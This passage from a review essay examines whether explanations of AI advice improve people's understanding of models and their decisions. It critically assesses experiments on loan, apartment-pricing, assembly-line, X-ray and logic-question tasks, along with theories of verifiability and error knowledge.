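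Other dissociations have narrower support. Only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the same presentation made people better at predicting a model and worse at correcting it. They found this repeatedly in large groups, but all their evidence on large mistakes comes from three unusual apartments. Only Buçinca and colleagues found the reversal in trust between predicting and deciding, and they repeated it only with the same meals and the same simulated AI.

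A positive correlation between outcomes can also be misleading. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people multiple-choice questions about short texts, with suggestions from a virtual agent. The suggestions came with either no explanation or one of seven kinds. People who rated the agent as more explainable trusted it more and answered more questions correctly, but explanations did not change how often people followed the suggestions. Participants also saw the right answer and their running score after every question, so those who were doing well may have rated the agent more generously.

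### How much weight the null results can bear

Several of these dissociations depend on a null result. If an explanation produced a statistically significant improvement in understanding but not in trust, trust may still have changed by an amount the experiment was too small to detect.

Cheng and colleagues had about 40 people in each group. With the black-box interactive version, trust was 0.24 points higher than in the control group, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.8. Rated understanding rose by 0.64 points with the same interface, which is within the interval for trust, so trust could have risen by just as much. For the white-box interactive version, the interval for trust runs from about −0.5 to +0.6, so a large increase is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

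The tests in an experiment may also differ in how sensitive they are to change. Cheng and colleagues' interfaces taught people exactly the material in the quiz, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers. Nothing comparable encouraged them to reconsider their trust. An explanation could therefore have a larger measured effect on understanding than on trust simply because the quiz was more sensitive than the measure of trust.

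This objection is weaker for the first two apartment experiments, which measured both understanding and reliance in dollars. The first had about 250 people per group and the second about 150. The researchers planned the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. They could still have missed a smaller difference. To claim that reliance did not change, they would need to state the smallest difference that matters and show that the true difference is smaller.

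Measures of how people handle wrong advice are often rough because participants see so few examples of it. The loan AI made only three mistakes in ten cases, and people could show self-reliance only on the mistakes where their own judgment had been correct. In the meal experiment, each person saw about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the difference between 63% and 48% is less than half a mistake per person. Experiments could include more errors, but participants might then notice that the AI was unreliable and treat it differently.

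Participants also had little at stake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, so nobody lost money by accepting an absurd price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Real buyers would probably look harder and miss the mistake less often. But the low stakes don't explain why people with clear models did worse than people with black-box models, since the stakes were the same for both groups.

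Experts might use the same information better than these mostly lay participants. For example, the researchers were looking for weaknesses in the model and saw from its formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms. This let them predict where the model would fail and design the three-bathroom apartments, while the same formula seemed to distract participants from the mistake.

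## Does better understanding lead to better use of AI advice?

Suppose the bank randomly chooses half of its loan officers to receive explanations. Those officers then predict the model better and make more correct decisions. Because the choice was random, the bank can conclude that the explanations caused both improvements. It can't conclude that the officers decided better because they understood the model better, as the assumed chain from explanation to performance requires. The explanations may have taught them how the model behaves and separately improved their decisions by making them read each application more carefully. The same limit applies to the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which explanations raised both rated understanding and accuracy.

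### Why two improvements don't reveal a cause

Comparing individual officers doesn't solve the problem, because those who understand the model best may also have more experience or try harder. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that people who won more often with an AI partner estimated its abilities more accurately. Understanding the partner may have helped them win, or they may have been more skilled at both playing the game and judging their partner.

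Sometimes people's behaviour can show that they are acting on their understanding of an AI. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers had planted failures in the AIs that participants could use. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood this could lure the enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. Someone who didn't know about the condition would have had little reason to do this, so understanding very probably changed what these participants did. The study also found more broadly that people with better mental models worked better with the AI, but this finding is open to the same doubt as the link between winning and knowing one's partner.

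Researchers often try to fill the gap with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to evaluate six job applicants with help from an AI that rated three of them 40% too low. Explanations made little difference when the AI was accurate, but kept people's ratings closer to the AI's when it was wrong. In the mediation analysis, the AI's accuracy affected trust entirely through whether its output violated people's expectations.

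However, the researchers only measured these violations and did not vary them separately. They had planned to treat the AI's perceived competence as the intermediate step, but changed the order while writing the paper because the new one made more theoretical sense. The analysis could not show which order was right, because it assumes one. A mediation analysis that put understanding between explanations and good decisions would have the same weakness.

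A stronger design changes officers' understanding of the model without showing anyone explanations while they decide. The bank could teach half of its officers about the model before they start and give the others an equally long lesson on something else. The lesson about the model could use short descriptions of how well it performs on particular groups of cases, like those in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). For example, officers might learn that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants. If the officers who learned about the model then made better decisions than the others, their understanding would be the likely cause, as long as the lesson had not also taught them about lending.

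Another design gives people explanations, then removes the explanations and tests people again on new cases. Any remaining gain must come from something they learned, but they may have learned about lending rather than about the model. To tell these apart, the bank could also switch to an equally accurate model that makes different mistakes.

| Why decisions improved | New cases, no explanations | New cases, no explanations, different model |
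|---|---|---|
| Officers learned where the model fails | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Officers learned about lending | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Officers used each explanation to check the answer | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) carried out the withdrawal test at Cardiff University for *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*. Their 57 psychology students learned to sort wines into two categories from seven measurements, such as alcohol content and hue. A control group had only the measurements. The other students also had a decision tree that approximated an AI's method, with one, two or three levels of questions. Everyone practised on 60 wines with feedback, then sorted 60 without feedback. The students with trees then took a final test without them.

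These students were much more accurate than the control group while they had the trees, but their accuracy fell significantly when the trees were removed. The researchers conclude that the trees helped performance even after they were removed, but the control group took no matching final test. The students given trees had sorted 120 wines before their final test, twice as many as the control group had sorted before its only test.

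The experiment also provides little evidence about the use of advice, because the students received none. They had been told that the AI was nearly perfect, so learning to imitate it was in effect learning to sort wine. Deeper trees raised the students' ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the AI, but their accuracy was very similar at all three depths, perhaps because the task had become too easy to show a difference.

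### Knowing where the model fails

If understanding a model improves people's decisions, the most obvious way is by helping them recognise when to override it. That requires knowledge of the model's errors (z), which someone can have without knowing how the model works. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) designed a game in which only knowledge of the model's errors would help.

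Online participants inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a button that gave them the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers generated the right answers at random, so participants could not learn to judge the objects themselves. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern that participants could discover from the feedback after each round.

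One participant had a Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

Participants earned more when a single description covered all the errors, such as red squares, than when they had to learn two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. The consistency of the errors also mattered. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the pattern, at a rate of 70% or 85%, a growing share of participants made the best choice as the game went on. The share stayed close to half when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't.

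That last result partly reflects the payments. With a 15% chance of error, accepting a recommendation earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even someone who knew the pattern had little to gain by accepting. The other comparisons are better evidence about learning. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different results when people work with them, depending on how easy the systems' errors are to learn.

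The same paper cites an earlier experiment on software updates, in which replacing a model with a more accurate one could make the human-AI team perform worse. This happened when the new model failed on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. The result is hard to explain unless people had been relying on what they knew about the old model's errors.

So knowing about an AI's errors can improve people's decisions, at least in favourable circumstances. Participants in the game found out immediately whether Marvin was right, and the button gave them a perfect alternative. The researchers also hired only 25 people for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless workers, which may have removed some who tried but never found the pattern.

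Language models are also less orderly than Marvin and have the odd combinations of strengths that Vafa and colleagues described. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) calls such uneven capabilities a "jagged frontier". A user who assumes that difficult questions are the risky ones will therefore look for errors in the wrong places.

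### Checking the answer instead

People may not need to know anything about a model if they can check its advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's recommendation.

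They give the example of a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through and draws the route. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The person needs to know what counts as a valid path, which is knowledge of the task, but doesn't need to know how the AI searches. The drawing doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI found its answer, because a route produced by a different method would be just as easy to check.

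Checking can be partial. Fok and Weld expect a drawing of 90% of the route to help because it leaves little to work out. Checking can also be one-sided, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, they predict that showing a route to the recommended exit would help little, while showing the shortest routes to all three would answer it.

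Most explanations in this field are more like the single route. In one of their examples, a film review praises the special effects at length and then concludes that the film was terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation makes the wrong answer look right. A model can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, leading the reader to reject both.

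Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and record whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They judge that the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation in five of the tests, and the combination did better in all five. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores.

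Two of those three tests come from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which Fok and Weld co-wrote. People used highlighted words to help them judge the sentiment of texts, and written reasons to help them answer logic questions. Another group saw only confidence scores. Without that group, the researchers might have attributed a gain to the explanations when it came from the AI's answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists the experiment among several in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

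The pattern across the 29 tests is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations as checkable or uncheckable when the results were already known. They classified written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but uncheckable for logic questions. It would be easy to classify a borderline explanation by whether it had worked. It would be fairer to have independent judges rate the explanations without seeing the results.

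Guo and colleagues object to the theory itself, arguing that verifiability is equivalent to usefulness only if the explanation directly reveals the truth. A less direct signal can be more useful if it prompts people to draw on information the model doesn't have. For example, a warning that the lending model is unreliable for seasonal workers wouldn't let a loan officer check any recommendation, but it might remind her that a local employer has just taken on staff for another year.

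Fok and Weld's own examples support this objection. They describe photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it goes wrong there, and someone who knows that an AI hardly ever raises a false alarm and so accepts its positive findings and scrutinises only the negative ones. These people use what they know about the system's errors, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' participants did, without being able to verify the individual output. Fok and Weld's claim is narrower than their slogan, because it concerns what an explanation of one output can add to such knowledge.

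Research on language models offers some support for checking. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when answers linked to sources, which they could check, or when incorrect explanations contained inconsistencies, which gave them a reason to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also increased reliance, mostly on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed.

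### Factory workers and radiologists

The clearest gains from explanations come from a task that is easy to check. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 Siemens factory workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and about half also saw a heatmap of the areas behind the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on images without one.

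| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers got better at both accepting correct predictions and overruling wrong ones, and 73% of them outperformed the AI alone. They took no longer per image. Radiologists' accuracy also improved, because they accepted more of the AI's correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of its mistakes. Senoner and colleagues include better overruling in their main explanation for the results, but overruling improved only among the factory workers.

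These figures for wrong predictions rest on very few images. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five images in each experiment, so the heatmaps changed the outcome for an average of about half a picture per worker and a third of an X-ray per radiologist.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that heatmaps let experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge. Their results could have another explanation, because the main experiments compare decisions rather than what people knew about the AI. A heatmap over a circuit board shows the worker where to look, and every worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, so a missing component was easy to see. When the researchers repeated the factory task with people from an online labour market, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers.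 If the benefit depended mainly on expert knowledge, the gap should have been larger. A shadow on a lung is harder to confirm by looking, which may be why the radiologists caught no more errors with heatmaps.

### The same support on two tasks

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, a revision of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of support on two tasks. The participants were students, and the AI was right on six of every ten questions. The researchers recorded how often students accepted the AI's right answers, and how often they rejected its wrong answers and found the correct ones.

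Students who worked alone on visual puzzles, which involved finding the missing panel in a pattern, were right 25% of the time. Those with AI support were right between 54% and 61% of the time, with no significant differences between the kinds of support. Students who read a language model's explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option recovered from 30 of 80. However, the comparison of recovery across all the groups with AI support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

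The results for explanations were much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 20 students in each group.

| Support | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy | Rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.85 |
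| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.26 |

Students who saw the language model's explanations were more accurate than the AI itself, and 24 percentage points more accurate than students who saw only its answers. Of those 24 points, 16 came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, students would have corrected fewer of its errors. However, the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, which is probably a mistake and makes the evidence on recovery less secure than the evidence on accuracy.

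An explanation of a logic question sets out an argument that the reader can check against the text step by step. The result therefore fits the theory that checking matters, although Fok and Weld had classed written reasons for logic questions as uncheckable. It also fits the theory that understanding matters, since students with these explanations rated their own understanding highest. But nobody tested whether they could predict the model's behaviour or say where it would fail. Cohen and colleagues note that the two tasks also differed in the AI model, the explanations and the probabilities, so the experiments can't show why explanations worked on one task and not the other.

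In the researchers' other puzzle study, explanations did not improve accuracy but made the 27 students more confident. Students' confidence before they saw any advice better predicted what they would do. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if most confident. Knowing when they are guessing is useful to people, but it is knowledge of themselves rather than of the AI.

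### When good reliance requires understanding

Whether someone has relied on advice well depends partly on how good reliance is defined. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, although no loan officer could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person follows the AI when it is more likely than the person to be right. Better understanding can help people decide when to follow the AI, but some of those decisions will still turn out badly by chance.

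People don't always need to understand a model to use its advice well. Someone with a drawn route through a maze can ignore how the AI works, and someone whose AI is far more accurate than she is on every kind of case should simply follow it. A reliable confidence score can also be enough. Cohen and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the puzzle answers of students who had seen the AI's probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's. Applying it required no understanding of the AI, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. They devised the rule after the experiment, so the gain may be overstated.

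The same rule would have been risky on the logic questions, where the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. When people can't check an answer and the model's confidence is a poor guide, they need another way to tell good advice from bad. This is often the case in lending, because a loan's outcome isn't known until years later. To do better than accepting all of the model's advice, a loan officer then needs to know something about where the model fails or have information about applicants that it lacks, but she doesn't need to know how it works.

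Understanding is also not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues' theorems imply that people need knowledge of their own to improve on a model. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's participants often lacked that knowledge when the model was unsure. People also have to apply what they know at the right moment, and in most of the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula made participants worse at correcting its large mistakes.

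Once Marvin's users knew where it failed, they could get the right answer by pressing a button, and they lost money if they didn't. A bank that teaches its officers that the model misjudges self-employed applicants has given them only that knowledge. The officers also need the applicants' accounts, and the time and authority to assess the applicants themselves.
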